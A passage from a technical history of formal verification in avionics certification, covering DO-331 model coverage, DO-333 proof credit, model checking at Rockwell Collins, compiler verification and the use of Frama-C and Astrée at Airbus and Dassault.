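For design models, DO-331 adds model coverage analysis, which plays a similar role to structural coverage of code. Engineers run the cases based on the requirements outside the model and find which parts of the model those cases never exercise. If the fire detector model has a reset input and no case uses it, either a case is missing, a requirement is missing, or the designer added a function that nobody asked for.

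This catches extra functions better than missing ones. If the designer had forgotten the reset, every part of the remaining model could still be covered. It also gives little evidence of whether the logic is right for all inputs, which is what model checking determines.

### From design models to model checking

Before model-based development, a company that wanted to use a model checker had to describe the design again in the checker's language. This took time, and engineers had reason to doubt whether results for the second description applied to the design. Once the design was an executable model, a tool could translate it.

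Rockwell Collins, an American avionics maker, and the University of Minnesota built a tool under a NASA programme that converts Simulink and SCADE models into Lustre. The tool simplifies the models in a series of small steps that preserve their meaning, then writes the result in the language of one of several model checkers and theorem provers. The simplification cut the time that the model checker NuSMV needed for one model from more than 29 hours to less than a second.

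Rockwell Collins first used model checking on a product for the FCS 5000, a family of flight control systems for business and regional jets. The team analysed the mode logic, which decides which automatic flight modes are active. The logic consisted of five interacting diagrams with 36 modes and 488 transitions. Each diagram was easy to follow alone, but the important requirements concerned combinations of modes. For example, the vertical mode could not be "Approach" unless the lateral mode was already "Approach".

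Miller reports 26 errors in an early version. The model checker found 17, translating the written requirements into Simulink exposed six, and inspections found three. The team judged that conventional testing and inspection might have missed 13 of the 17 errors found by the model checker and would probably have missed one more. Nobody ran the conventional checks for comparison, so these estimates are opinions.

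The largest study concerned the window manager of the ADGS-2100 cockpit display system, which decides what information appears on each screen. If a component fails, the software moves the most important information to a working screen, so a mistake could hide data that the pilots need. The model had 16,117 basic blocks in five components, one of which could reach about 1.5 × 10³⁷ states, far too many to check one by one. NuSMV represents large sets of states as logical formulas and took roughly 20 seconds per property.

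The team checked 563 properties and corrected 98 design errors. One simple property was that any available screen must show something. At first the models needed hours of manual adjustment, and specialists did all the checking. After the team automated the translation, the display developers began writing properties themselves. By the end they ran the checks several times a day, usually after each design change.

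More than half of the errors (56) came from the component with the fewest properties (43). It also contained two-thirds of the blocks, so it may have had more places for mistakes. Either way, the number of properties is a poor guide to how thorough a check has been. Testers can measure test coverage, but according to Whalen and colleagues, measures of whether requirements were complete were not yet usable on an industrial scale.

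### The trial against testing at Lockheed Martin

The window manager study had no test team for comparison, but a trial that the US Air Force funded with Lockheed Martin did. It used the flight control program of an unmanned aircraft. A Lockheed Martin team tested the software, and a Rockwell Collins team used model checking. Both started with the same models and requirements and did not communicate directly. The trial covered the logic that detects and resets failed sensors, which consisted almost entirely of yes-or-no values and short lists of modes.

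The Rockwell Collins team checked 62 properties and found 12 errors. The testers found none, although Miller says they spent almost 50% more time. The comparison excluded the work both teams had done to improve their tools.

One of the errors shows why testing could miss them. The aircraft had three copies of a sensor, and the software was supposed to declare a copy failed only if it disagreed with the other two for several steps in a row. The design used one counter for all three. If the limit were five steps, and sensor A disagreed for four steps and recovered, then sensor B disagreed on the fifth, the counter would reach five and the software would declare B failed after a single bad reading. A tester would have to think of two sensors disagreeing one after the other with exactly that timing. The model checker found the sequence automatically, and the designers gave each sensor its own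 counter.

The trial supports model checking for this kind of logic, but the count of 12 errors to none overstates the difference. None of the errors was rated severe enough to affect flight safety. Three arose because that release had not yet implemented some requirements, and one was redundant. The testing was also not the full programme that certification requires, so the trial does not show what such a programme would have missed.

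The effort figures from Whalen and colleagues are more useful to a company deciding whether to adopt the method. The whole analysis took 399.8 hours, most of them spent extending the translation tools. Work that every project would have to repeat took about 130 hours, and checking all the properties took about seven minutes of computer time. Lockheed Martin later supplied a revised design with ten more requirements. Adapting the model, checking it and interpreting the results took about eight hours, and six of the new properties failed because of one logic error.

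#### Assumptions and arithmetic

A model checker tries every input, including ones that cannot occur in flight. Engineers exclude these by adding assumptions about the software's environment, and a wrong assumption can invalidate the analysis. If two assumptions contradict each other, no state satisfies both, and every property is trivially true. If an assumption is too narrow, the tool skips inputs that could cause a failure. Whalen and colleagues cite the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost after its software reused an assumption about horizontal speed from Ariane 4. They therefore ran each analysis without assumptions first, and preferred making the design tolerate an unusual input to assuming it could not occur.

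Arithmetic was a harder limit because the checker could not reason about floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store decimals. In a second phase, the Rockwell Collins team analysed software that computes commands for the aircraft's six control surfaces from dozens of decimal numbers. The team replaced the floating-point numbers with a less precise format. This made the analysis unsound, so although it found errors, it could not prove that none remained.

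A proof about a model must also hold for the program. With a Simulink design, one tool translates the diagram for the model checker and another generates the code, so the proof may not hold for the code if the tools interpret a block differently. SCADE has an advantage because its language definition governs both translations, and KCG's qualification is evidence that the code follows the model. DO-333 later set out how such a proof could earn certification credit. The Rockwell Collins studies were worthwhile even without credit because they found errors before anyone had written code. Cofer, Whalen and Miller argue that model-based tools changed the balance of costs and benefits for formal methods in industry.

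### Later use

There are few independent figures on how many aircraft projects use design models, and most published estimates of the savings come from companies that sell the tools. *A Set of Rules for Production of Design Models* (Sarkis and Vieira Dias, 2014), written at the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer, said that the use of models in aerospace was increasing and that earlier standards had not supported it properly. By 2023 Ansys was publishing a second edition of its handbook, organised around the objectives of DO-178C and DO-331.

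The Munich process shows more clearly what the approach now involves for a small organisation. Dmitriev and colleagues designed it for makers of drones and air taxis, many of which lack certification experience. They cite an estimate that meeting DO-178C at level C can add more than 150 per cent to the cost of good consumer software. They selected DO-178C objectives by importance, ease of automation and the chance of reusing the results, and tried the process on a system that lets a pilot disconnect the autopilot. The project was not certified, and the selection left out some of what DO-178C requires.

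Formal analysis is an ordinary part of the toolchain in this process. Simulink Design Verifier searches the diagrams for design errors, and Polyspace Code Prover uses abstract interpretation to show that certain run-time errors cannot occur in the source code. SCADE has a comparable tool. Its users can state a property in the design notation by drawing it as another block in the diagram, called an observer, which outputs "true" as long as the property holds. The tool then tries to prove that the output is always true. The Ansys handbook demonstrates this with a safety property of a landing gear controller.

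## DO-333: how proof earns certification credit (2011)

RTCA published DO-333, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, alongside DO-178C on 13 December 2011. DO-278A is the matching standard for air traffic management systems. The supplement identifies how the objectives of both standards change when a company uses formal methods, and it adds guidance that DO-178B lacked. According to the NASA study *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, an applicant who follows the supplement can earn certification credit for a proof without first justifying formal methods as an alternative method.

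A company that writes its requirements in a formal notation but verifies them by review and testing can ignore the supplement. A company can also prove a few properties of one component and verify everything else under DO-178C alone. Joyce describes the supplement as following the main standard almost paragraph by paragraph and covering only what may differ. Most objectives stay the same, but the supplement changes the kinds of evidence that can satisfy them.

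### Conditions on the method

The applicant first has to show that the method is formal. Brown and colleagues, who described the draft in 2010, list three conditions. Every notation must have a precise, mathematically defined syntax and meaning. The applicant must justify the soundness of each analysis, and must describe and justify every assumption, such as the range of an input or the behaviour of the target computer.

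Engineers usually analyse a simplified model, so the model must be a conservative representation, which means that anything true of the model is also true of the original. In Joyce's example, a system turns electrical power on when it receives input x and off when it receives z, and input y can turn the power back on. If engineers delete y from the model, they can prove that after z the power stays off until x arrives, which is false of the original system. To leave out y safely, they have to let the power in the model come on at any time while it is off. They can then no longer prove the false statement, but they can still prove the true one, that after x the power stays on until z arrives.

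Soundness is harder to demonstrate. Joyce distinguishes the soundness of the logic, the software tool, any axioms that engineers add, and their assumptions about the subject matter. A logic may rest on decades of published mathematics, while the tool that applies it is a large program with bugs. Joyce asked what evidence of soundness a company should give a certification authority. The committee left this open because it wanted guidance that would suit every established kind of formal method and, it hoped, later ones too, so each applicant still had to settle the question with its authority.

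Any tool that supports the analysis must meet the ordinary tool qualification rules. A proof tool cannot introduce an error into the software, so at level A it needs only TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the company also relies on its results to omit other work. A company may be able to leave the prover unqualified and instead qualify a smaller program that checks its output.

Few formal methods tools had been qualified, so NASA, with encouragement from the FAA, paid Rockwell Collins to investigate whether qualifying them was feasible, with the University of Iowa as a subcontractor. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, the work ran from 2014 to 2016. The project identified obstacles to qualification, proposed ways around them and worked through examples with open-source tools, including the model checker Kind 2.

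### What proof can replace

Formal analysis can support most of the objectives that engineers otherwise meet by reviewing documents and code. If two successive stages, such as high-level and low-level requirements, are both formal, engineers can prove that the later stage complies with the earlier one. The same proof covers half of traceability, because it shows that the later stage omits nothing. For the other half, engineers have to show that the later stage adds nothing, meaning that each item in it is needed to satisfy something in the earlier one.

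A tool can also search a set of formal requirements for contradictions. Brown and colleagues insist that engineers resolve any it finds before further analysis. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a prover could otherwise "prove" any program correct.

Proof suits some requirements better than testing does, because it can show that something always or never happens, which no finite set of tests can do in general. Being able to express a requirement in the formal notation is evidence that engineers can verify it, just as being able to write a test case is. A syntax checker can enforce many of the company's writing standards. Formal analysis can also show that the barriers between programs sharing a computer will hold.

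People still have to judge where the requirements came from. If designers add a derived requirement, such as waiting for three high readings before reporting a fire, no proof can show that it should exist. Reviewers also have to check the translation of each requirement into logic, and Brown and colleagues warn that this check may be difficult if the two versions differ greatly in form.

The larger savings come from replacing tests. DO-333 allows formal analysis to replace tests of whether the compiled program complies with its low-level requirements and is robust to abnormal inputs. In principle, analysis can also replace tests against the high-level requirements. It can also establish the worst-case running time and the maximum use of the stack, the memory for temporary data. Analysis suits both better than testing does, because a tester rarely knows which inputs produce the worst case.

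DO-333 still requires some testing. A test on the target computer exercises the compiled program, the processor and the connected devices together, without relying on a model of any of them.

### A contract for the two-sensor average

The earlier example of a program that averages two sensor readings shows how these rules apply. The program adds two 16-bit readings, a and b, and halves the sum. To prevent overflow, it first rejects any reading outside the range from −16,383 to 16,383. Suppose that the engineers write it in C and state its low-level requirements as a contract with two cases:

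| Case | When it applies | Required outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Both readings are within the range | average = (a + b) ÷ 2, rounded towards zero; valid = true |
| Fault | At least one reading is outside the range | valid = false |

The proof tool turns the program and contract into logical statements, at least one for each path through the code. In the normal case, the tool has to show that the sum lies between −32,766 and 32,766, which fits in 16 bits, and that the program returns half of it. In the fault case, it has to show that the program sets "valid" to false. These are simple arithmetic statements that an automatic prover should settle without help.

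The proof covers all 4.3 billion pairs of readings. The range check contains four conditions, two for each sensor, so MC/DC would require at least five tests. Suppose the programmer types 16,384 instead of 16,383 in both the upper and lower limits. The check now accepts about 1.07 billion pairs, and exactly one of them, 16,384 and 16,384, overflows. Five tests could achieve MC/DC without including that pair, and a tester who checks the limits one sensor at a time would also miss it. The prover cannot prove the statement about the sum, because 32,768 does not fit in a signed 16-bit integer.

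The wording of the contract matters as much as the proof. The earlier contract required only that the result lie between the two readings or equal one of them, so a program that always returned the first reading would satisfy it. A reviewer has to notice that this contract is weaker than the instruction to return the average.

The proof also assumes a size for ordinary integers, which in C varies from one processor to another. On most 32-bit processors the program would add the readings in 32 bits, and the sum would always fit. If an engineer leaves the proof tool on its 32-bit setting but the aircraft has a 16-bit processor, the tool will report that no overflow is possible even if the programmer has forgotten the range check. The applicant has to state and justify assumptions like this.

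The table shows how far the proof satisfies the main objectives.

| What the applicant has to show | Evidence for the average function | Does the proof satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The low-level requirements comply with the high-level requirements | A reviewer compares the contract with an English sentence | No, because the high-level requirement is not formal |
| The low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and verifiable | The contract has an exact meaning, and a tool shows that its two cases never overlap | Yes |
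| The source code complies with the low-level requirements | The tool proves both cases for every pair of readings | Yes |
| The compiled program complies with the low-level requirements | The proof about the source code, with evidence that the compiler preserved the result | Yes, if that evidence is good enough |
| The compiled program is robust to abnormal inputs at this level | A broken cable that delivers 32,767 falls under the fault case | Yes, on the same condition |
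| The compiled program complies with the high-level requirements | Tests of the whole program with real or simulated sensors | No |
| The compiled program is compatible with the target computer | Tests on the processor, with separate analyses of running time and stack | No |

#### A real function of the same kind

Dordowsky tried this on a very similar function from a pilot assistance system for a military helicopter. The software reads two temperature sensors every half second and averages the readings if they roughly agree. If they disagree several times in a row, it reports an error. The company had already developed the software under DO-178B at level D, and the German military authority had accepted it in 2014. Dordowsky wrote contracts for the function and three others that it depends on, and tried to prove the code with Frama-C, an open-source tool for C programs.

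For the main function, the tool generated 22 statements and proved 17. For the function that converts voltages to temperatures, it proved 221 of 237 and ran out of time on 15. It could not process the function that reads the hardware, because that code used features specific to one compiler, so engineers would have to review it by hand. The timeouts were still unexplained when the study ended.

An unproved statement does not necessarily mean the code is wrong, but Dordowsky treats it like a failed test, which the applicant has to explain. Some statements could not be proved. The contract could not refer to the program's internal variables, so Dordowsky added "ghost" variables that exist only for the proof and had to assert without proof that they matched the real ones. Under DO-333, each such assertion would need a justification.

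Formalising the requirements also exposed mistakes in them. The English text was inaccurate about how many consecutive disagreements the software should tolerate, and ambiguous about which temperature to report after a lasting disagreement. The code was correct in both cases. These findings came from writing the contracts and attempting the proofs, so the company would have benefited even with an incomplete proof. But the added annotations were about as long as the source code, or longer, and Dordowsky recommended the method only for highly safety-critical software and with an experienced consultant available.

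### What replaces structural coverage

Structural coverage is the most awkward objective for proof because proof does not run the code. Brown and colleagues therefore returned to the purposes of measuring coverage, which are to find missing tests, missing requirements, and dead or deactivated code. DO-333 sets out four activities that serve the same purposes: showing that each requirement is completely covered, showing that the set of requirements is complete, detecting unintended data flow, and detecting extraneous code.

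#### Complete coverage of each requirement

A sound proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, so no test cases are missing. The remaining risk is that an assumption is false, so the applicant must verify all of them. For the average function, the assumptions include the size of the processor's integers. The code now enforces the range of the sensors, so that range is no longer an assumption.

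#### Completeness of the set of requirements

The applicant has to show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. A tool can check that the two cases of the contract cover every pair of readings. But the fault case does not specify the average, so a program that left the previous average in place, or returned any other number, would satisfy the contract. Any other aircraft software that used the average without checking "valid" would then be using an arbitrary value. The engineers can fix this by requiring the average to be zero in the fault case.

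Dordowsky found the same kind of omission in the helicopter software. The function sets a variable that records whether the temperature is too high or too low, but the requirements did not specify its value in every case. The original programmers assumed that it should otherwise stay unchanged and wrote the code that way. Another programmer could have written code that changed it without breaking any requirement. The tool did not report the gap, because the code met the contract as written.

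Moy and Ledinot explain that engineers can detect obvious omissions by checking that each case of a contract mentions every output, and then complete the check by manual review. According to Brown and colleagues, a company that cannot show that its requirements are complete has to go back to structural coverage, which means running tests.

Requirements can be complete in this sense and still be insufficient. If one sensor fails and reads 0, the average is wrong even though the contract fully specifies it. The helicopter software's designers included a requirement for sensors that disagree, but the simpler function has none. No formal method can find every such gap. Structural coverage would have missed this one, because tests could run every line of the average function without revealing it.

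#### Unintended data flow

The applicant must also show that the outputs depend only on the intended inputs. For the average function, the engineers would specify that "average" and "valid" depend on the two readings and that the function changes nothing else. SPARK and Frama-C both have notations for such specifications, and their tools check the code against them automatically.

Suppose a programmer leaves in a debugging line that copies the first reading into memory shared with another program. The line does not affect the average, so the original proof still succeeds. Every test runs the line, so structural coverage gives no warning. The data flow analysis reports that the function has changed a variable it should not touch, so in this case the substitute catches an error that structural coverage misses.

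#### Extraneous code

The last activity is to look for code that does not correspond to any requirement. If the earlier activities have succeeded, any code that can run has only the effects that the requirements allow, so the remaining problem is unreachable code.

If the programmer adds a second check after the division to report an error when the average exceeds 16,383, the error-reporting code can never run, because the range check has already excluded such readings. The tool will still prove that this code meets its contract, since reaching it would require the average to be both above the limit and not above it, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Testers would notice that no test ran the code.

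DO-333 requires review, or an analysis that is not formal, to find extraneous code. Moy and Ledinot explain that no practical tool can find all of it without raising too many false alarms. A tool that misses some is unsound for this purpose, even if it is sound for proving that the code meets its contract. The review takes minutes for a short function but substantial effort for a large program, and it depends more on human attention than the coverage measurement it replaces.

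#### Proof and tests in the same component

Joyce reported in 2011 that some members of the subgroup doubted whether anyone could find unintended functions with the tools then available. Without a practical substitute, a company might have to do almost as much testing as it would without formal methods. Two years later, Moy and Ledinot described how Airbus handled all four activities, mostly by combining data flow analysis with manual review. Their account of Dassault-Aviation covers only the first three and does not explain how the company looked for extraneous code.

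The subgroup also concluded that a company could establish coverage for a component by proof or by testing, but not by a combination. If engineers prove most of a component's requirements and test the rest, they still have to measure structural coverage with tests for the whole component. For Dordowsky's voltage conversion function, where 15 of 237 statements timed out, the company would have had to finish the proofs, explain the gaps to the authority's satisfaction or test the whole function. A nearly complete proof can therefore save very little testing. The subgroup left open the possibility that researchers would find a practical way to combine proof and testing.

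### From source code to the program that flies

Engineers normally prove properties of the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled program. DO-333 added an objective to address this gap. If the applicant verifies that the compiler preserved the proven properties, a proof about the source code can count as evidence about the compiled program. Brown and colleagues compare this to the established practice of measuring test coverage on the source code to judge tests of the compiled program.

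The most common approach is to trace the compiled code back to the source. Engineers restrict the programming language to features that compile predictably and choose compiler settings that preserve the order of operations. They can also use traceability analyses supplied by compiler makers. *Formal Analysis and Verification of Airborne Software Based on DO-333* (2020), from East China Normal University, follows this approach for an air data computer, which calculates quantities such as pressure and temperature from an aircraft's sensors. It analyses the smallest set of source code structures that make up the program to show how the compiled code corresponds to each one.

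This takes little effort for the averaging function, which contains only comparisons, an addition, a division and assignments. The method is less convincing if the compiler optimises, because it may then translate the same structure differently in different places. Companies that want a simple argument therefore have to leave optimisation off, which makes the code slower.

The alternative is to analyse the compiled program directly, which avoids the compiler question. Tools such as aiT and StackAnalyzer do this for running time and stack use, which depend on the compiler and the processor and so are hard to judge from the source code. Moy and Ledinot consider verification of functional properties, such as whether a function returns the right average, feasible only through the source code. Compilation removes much of the structure that contracts refer to, such as the names and types of variables.

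Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, suggests checking for compiler errors with tests that the company has to run anyway. SPARK contracts can run as part of the program, checking at each call that the function does what the contract specifies. If the compiler has mistranslated a function, its contract will very probably fail during the integration tests, in which engineers run the assembled program. The engineers then run the same tests with the contracts switched off and compare the outputs, to confirm that the checks did not affect the rest of the code. Moy works for AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, and states that AdaCore had discussed the process with the FAA and EASA.

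This method is weaker if the contract repeats the code. The contract for the average function contains the expression (a + b) ÷ 2, and so does the program. A compiler that mistranslates division may make the same mistake in both, and the check will then pass. The engineers could add a check in a different form, for example that twice the average differs from the sum by no more than one. Because the method relies on testing, it gives high confidence in the compiler only for the paths that the integration tests exercise.

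#### A compiler with a proof

CompCert, a C compiler from the French research institute Inria, is a more general solution. Its developers used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that the assembly code CompCert produces behaves as the C source code specifies. The proof applies to every program CompCert compiles, so a company does not have to re-examine the output for each project.

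The guarantee does not apply to programs whose behaviour C leaves undefined, such as those that read beyond the end of an array, so a company must first prove that its program has no such errors. It stops at assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into the final program. It also depends on the accuracy of CompCert's mathematical description of the processor.

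An applicant who uses a proved compiler must still persuade the authority that the proof supports their particular claim. In 2017 Moy wrote that no reasonable approach seemed able to show that a compiler preserves a program's meaning in all possible cases. That view is hard to reconcile with CompCert for C, but CompCert does not compile SPARK, which is based on Ada.

### The NASA case studies

DO-333 lists objectives and activities but does not show what a finished set of evidence should look like. NASA expected applicants and authorities to need more guidance, and in 2012 it commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins. The main result was three worked examples by Cofer and Miller of Rockwell Collins, who had earlier model-checked cockpit and flight control software without seeking certification credit. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* describes the report as an aid to both applicants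 and certification authorities.

All three examples concern the same two-channel flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's position and motion with what the pilots have selected and calculates steering commands. Cofer and Miller used theorem proving in one example, model checking in another and abstract interpretation in the third. In each, they focused on evidence that could satisfy the verification objectives in Section 6 of DO-178C, which covers the reviews, analyses and tests described above.

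Using a single product makes it easier to compare what each technique contributes. But the three examples cover different aspects of the system, so they do not show which technique would have worked best on the same problem. Cofer and Miller also point out that engineers could apply each technique to documents and objectives outside the examples. They did not attempt a complete certification, so the examples do not establish that an authority would have accepted the evidence.

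DO-333 also leaves some questions about theorem proving unresolved. Joyce listed several that a company would have to settle with its certification authority, including how to document the results and whether to limit the number and complexity of the requirements that one proof covers.

The Chinese study of the air data computer shows how to combine several techniques on a single program. The researchers wrote the requirements in Event-B, a notation related to the B method used on Paris metro line 14, and used its tool, Rodin, to prove compliance and traceability. They turned the requirements into contracts for the C code and checked them with VCC, a deductive proof tool. They then searched for run-time errors with Polyspace. One requirement stated that a pressure reading beyond its limit stays valid until it has exceeded the limit for ten cycles in a row, a condition that is easy to code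 wrong by one cycle.

The researchers found 16 errors through formal verification and review, but they did not compare this approach with conventional testing. The study is more useful as a demonstration that existing tools can cover every stage from requirements to compiled code, although the engineers had to learn a different notation or tool for almost every stage.

In 2017, just over five years after DO-333 was published, Moy wrote that no certification project had yet acknowledged using it. He attributed this to the lack of a general consensus about how to apply it, despite the committee's considerable efforts to explain it.

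## How aircraft makers have used proof (2001–2026)

By 2017, when Moy wrote that no certification project had acknowledged using DO-333, Airbus had been proving parts of its flight software for 15 years. Airbus started under DO-178B, so it had to negotiate credit for its proofs as an alternative method. Most public information about proof in production comes from Airbus's engineers and the makers of their tools, with less from Dassault Aviation, the French maker of Falcon business jets.

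### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus began moving formal tools from its researchers to its software teams in 2001. At a software engineering conference, Airbus (2004) gave its criteria for the tools. Ordinary avionics developers had to be able to use them, and the new process had to bring early benefits and fit easily into existing work.

*Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes how Airbus replaced unit tests with proof for a critical A380 application. Only the detailed design and the verification of individual functions changed. The substitution was fairly simple because Airbus wrote its low-level requirements function by function, with one design unit for each C function.

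Airbus calls this technique unit proof. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues (2009), in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, date its industrial use to 2002 and describe the tool, Caveat, which carries out deductive proofs about C programs. The work has three steps:

1. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements for each function as a contract in Caveat's logical notation.
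2. A programmer writes the function in C.
3. An engineer gives the contract and the code to Caveat, which first works out what data the function reads and writes. The engineer compares this with the design, and Caveat then tries to prove the contract.

Caveat did not usually finish the proofs by itself. When a formula remained unproved, the engineer could transform it step by step, with the tool controlling each step, until it reduced to "true" or the engineer saw why it could not. The designers were responsible for the contracts, but the team also needed someone who knew enough logic to deal with the unproved formulas.

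Caveat analysed each function separately, using stand-ins for the functions it called. This kept the proofs small but missed one kind of mistake. If one function returns a temperature in kelvin and the designer of another expects degrees Celsius, both functions can satisfy their own contracts and still give a wrong result together. Airbus was studying proofs about groups of functions, but Souyris and colleagues knew of no affordable way to prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements. Airbus continued to test the assembled program against its high-level requirements, which were still written in ordinary language.

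#### Persuading the authorities

Airbus had to qualify Caveat as a verification tool, which meant running it on representative cases and checking that it gave the expected results. Structural coverage was harder to replace. Airbus argued that its contracts covered all the behaviour of the code, and supported this with further proofs and reviews.

DO-333 later turned a similar argument into a standard activity, probably in part because Hervé Delseny of Airbus helped to write both the 2009 paper and DO-178C. The supplement therefore partly recorded what Airbus had already persuaded its authorities to accept, while companies without that experience had to learn from the document.

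By 2013 Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proof on the A380, the A400M military transport and the A350. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort than unit testing, even counting the work of checking the compiler's output. They attribute the reduction mainly to maintenance, because the process tool reran the proofs automatically after a change. They give no figures for Airbus, and *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) notes that Airbus has not released any financial estimates. It cites typical savings of 30 to 50 per cent from industry surveys, which are weak evidence of what Airbus saved.

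### Running time, stack use and run-time errors

Airbus also introduced aiT for worst-case running time and StackAnalyzer for stack use, and it qualified both for certification credit.

Airbus fixes the order of tasks in its most critical programs at design time, so to show that a program meets its deadlines, engineers mainly need a safe upper bound on each task's running time. The tool aiT computes these bounds using a model of the processor and its memory controller, and it overestimates where it can't be exact. An overestimate is safe, but a large one may lead engineers to conclude that a task doesn't fit in its allotted time when it does.

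Airbus took longer to adopt a tool for detecting run-time errors. Astrée, another abstract interpretation tool, searches C programs for errors such as overflow and division by zero. Its makers tailored it to control programs generated from SCADE or the Airbus tool that preceded SCADE. On these programs it raised almost no false alarms and could analyse 500,000 lines fast enough for an industrial project. Airbus was still validating Astrée for future use in 2009, and in 2018 its engineers used it before certification.

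In *Relation to safety standards*, AbsInt, which sells all three tools, lists eight DO-333 objectives that at least one of the tools can help meet. It notes that some testing is still necessary, for example to show how the program handles interrupts and transient hardware faults.

Souyris and colleagues give a further reason to keep testing. Airbus usually develops flight control computers and their software almost from scratch for each new aircraft, so software tests on the real computer also expose hardware faults. With fewer tests, there are fewer chances to find these faults early, so proof saves less than one would expect from the number of tests it replaces.

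### Contracts for every function

Airbus's early proofs had a limited effect on cost. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) put verification at about 70 per cent of development costs and rising. Most designs were still informal, so engineers had to prepare the inputs for the proof tools by hand. Where they used unit tests, they worked out the inputs and expected results from pseudo-code, and colleagues reviewed the tests.

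The company therefore redesigned the process around formal contracts and called it "New Ways of Working". It aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent. Designers write the contracts in DCSL, a language Airbus created for them. A compiler translates each contract either into input for a proof tool or into a test program that checks whether each result is correct. The team can switch between proof and testing without changing the design.

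Frama-C, the open-source tool that Dordowsky tried on helicopter software, replaced Caveat. Its main developer is the CEA, a French public research organisation. According to slides from a 2021 lecture at the Collège de France, Airbus's operational teams have used Frama-C under a support contract since 2017.

#### A function from a real driver

Brahmi and colleagues published one of their contracts. The function belongs to a driver for direct memory access, a hardware feature that copies data without occupying the processor. It reads a status register and reports whether a copy has finished. The contract has three cases:

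| Busy bit | Error bit | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Set | Either | "Busy" |
| Clear | Set | "Transfer error" |
| Clear | Clear | "OK" |

The contract also requires the function to read the register exactly once. The hardware can change the register at any moment, so a function that read it twice could combine the busy bit from one moment with the error bit from another. A tester would have to make the register change between the two reads to notice this, but the proof tool detects the extra read without that.

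The proof tool also checks that the three cases cover every possible state, which is part of the evidence that replaces structural coverage. Frama-C proved this function automatically.

Functions with loops need more work because an engineer usually has to write a loop invariant, a statement that remains true after every pass through the loop. For a loop that adds up sensor readings, the invariant might be that the total so far equals the sum of the readings already processed. Without an invariant, the prover can't verify a loop that may run any number of times.

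#### How much the tools prove

After two years, about 60 developers were using the process for all three of the company's new avionics software products (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019, *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*).

| Measure | Early 2018 figures | 2019 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Two, medium-sized | Three |
| Share of code verified by proof | About 90% of the implementation | 98.5% of 3,315 C functions |
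| Work left to engineers | About 10% of proofs, after they had written the invariants | Interactive proof for 75 functions (2.3%) |
| Functions that needed loop invariants | Not reported | 336 (10%) |

The first set of figures counts proofs and the second counts functions, so they are not directly comparable. The 98.5 per cent leaves out 230 assembly language routines, which the team had to test. If they are included, proof covered about 92 per cent of the 3,545 functions and routines. The slides give the assembly routines as 0.65 per cent of the total, but 230 out of 3,545 is 6.5 per cent.

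*From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017), a CEA presentation on the work with Airbus, describes a similar rise in the share of proofs that Frama-C completes automatically. All these figures come from Airbus or the tool's developer. They also depend partly on how Airbus writes its software. It keeps functions small, follows strict coding rules and falls back on testing for code poorly suited to proof, such as code using linked lists.

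Each function is either proved or tested in full, and the tested ones need structural coverage. DO-333 does not allow a company to combine proof and testing within a component, so this depends on the certification authority accepting a single function as a component.

#### Tools that cover one another's assumptions

Frama-C assumes that arithmetic does not overflow and that pointers are valid to keep its proofs automatic. Astrée checks these assumptions across the whole program. Fluctuat bounds the rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic, and if they are small enough, the prover can treat the numbers as exact. Because the CompCert compiler is proved correct, the results for the C code also hold for the compiled program.

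Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, present this combination as a standard for other fields and report that Astrée now handles programs of a few million lines. Miné is one of Astrée's designers.

CompCert also lets Airbus use an optimising compiler on level A software without tracing the compiled code back to the source by hand. Bernardi and colleagues report that CompCert reduced the worst-case execution time of some Airbus software by 12 per cent.

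#### Results so far

Airbus had not reached its target of 75 per cent by 2018. Its engineers had no definite measurements but were confident of halving the cost of design and unit verification. A year later they reported that projects were on schedule and showing the expected benefits, although none was complete.

Two of the problems they listed came from how developers used the method. Some split the software into too many small functions. Others wrote the code before the contract, and a contract written to match existing code can repeat its mistakes.

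Airbus made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it develops in-house. The authority accepted the plans for the new products, and the slides present CompCert as part of compliance with DO-333. This comes close to the public acknowledgement that Moy had found missing two years earlier. The next planned uses were the flight warning computer of Airbus's single-aisle aircraft and a computer for ATR, which makes regional turboprops.

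### Dassault's robustness proofs

*Formal Verification of Hand-Coded Software* (Ledinot and Pariente, 2006) describes an early attempt at Dassault to prove safety properties of hand-written C code. The company's better-known results concern its Falcon jets' flight control software, which a tool generates from design models. Since 2004, a Dassault team has used formal verification experimentally to show that this software is robust to abnormal inputs.

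The model contains a few hundred assertions, which are conditions that must always hold inside the program. Most limit a value to a range, such as requiring that the input to a square root function never be negative. Dassault wanted to show that no external input, normal or abnormal, could violate an assertion. Its engineers had found that testing for this was expensive and inconclusive, because a tester has to guess which combination of inputs might push an internal value out of range. They had relied on design rules and manual analysis instead.

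The team analysed units of about 50,000 lines of C with Frama-C. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 per cent of the assertions, and deductive proof with automatic provers handled the rest. The same analysis showed that the code had no run-time errors such as overflow.

Moy and Ledinot estimate that the manual analysis took a person-month for every release of the software. Setting up the formal analysis also took about a person-month, mostly for an expert to find a few extra assertions about numerical functions. After that, the engineers who check the model could rerun it themselves. The formal analysis would therefore save no time on the first release but about a person-month on each later one, provided that no major change to the algorithms forced the expert to start again.

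Emmanuel Ledinot worked for Dassault, so this too is a company's estimate of its own results, and the sum is small for an aircraft programme. The stronger argument for the method is that it replaced human judgement about ranges with a calculation that covers all of them. It did not replace a test campaign, so the figure is little guide to what a company would save by giving up unit testing.

### What kept others away

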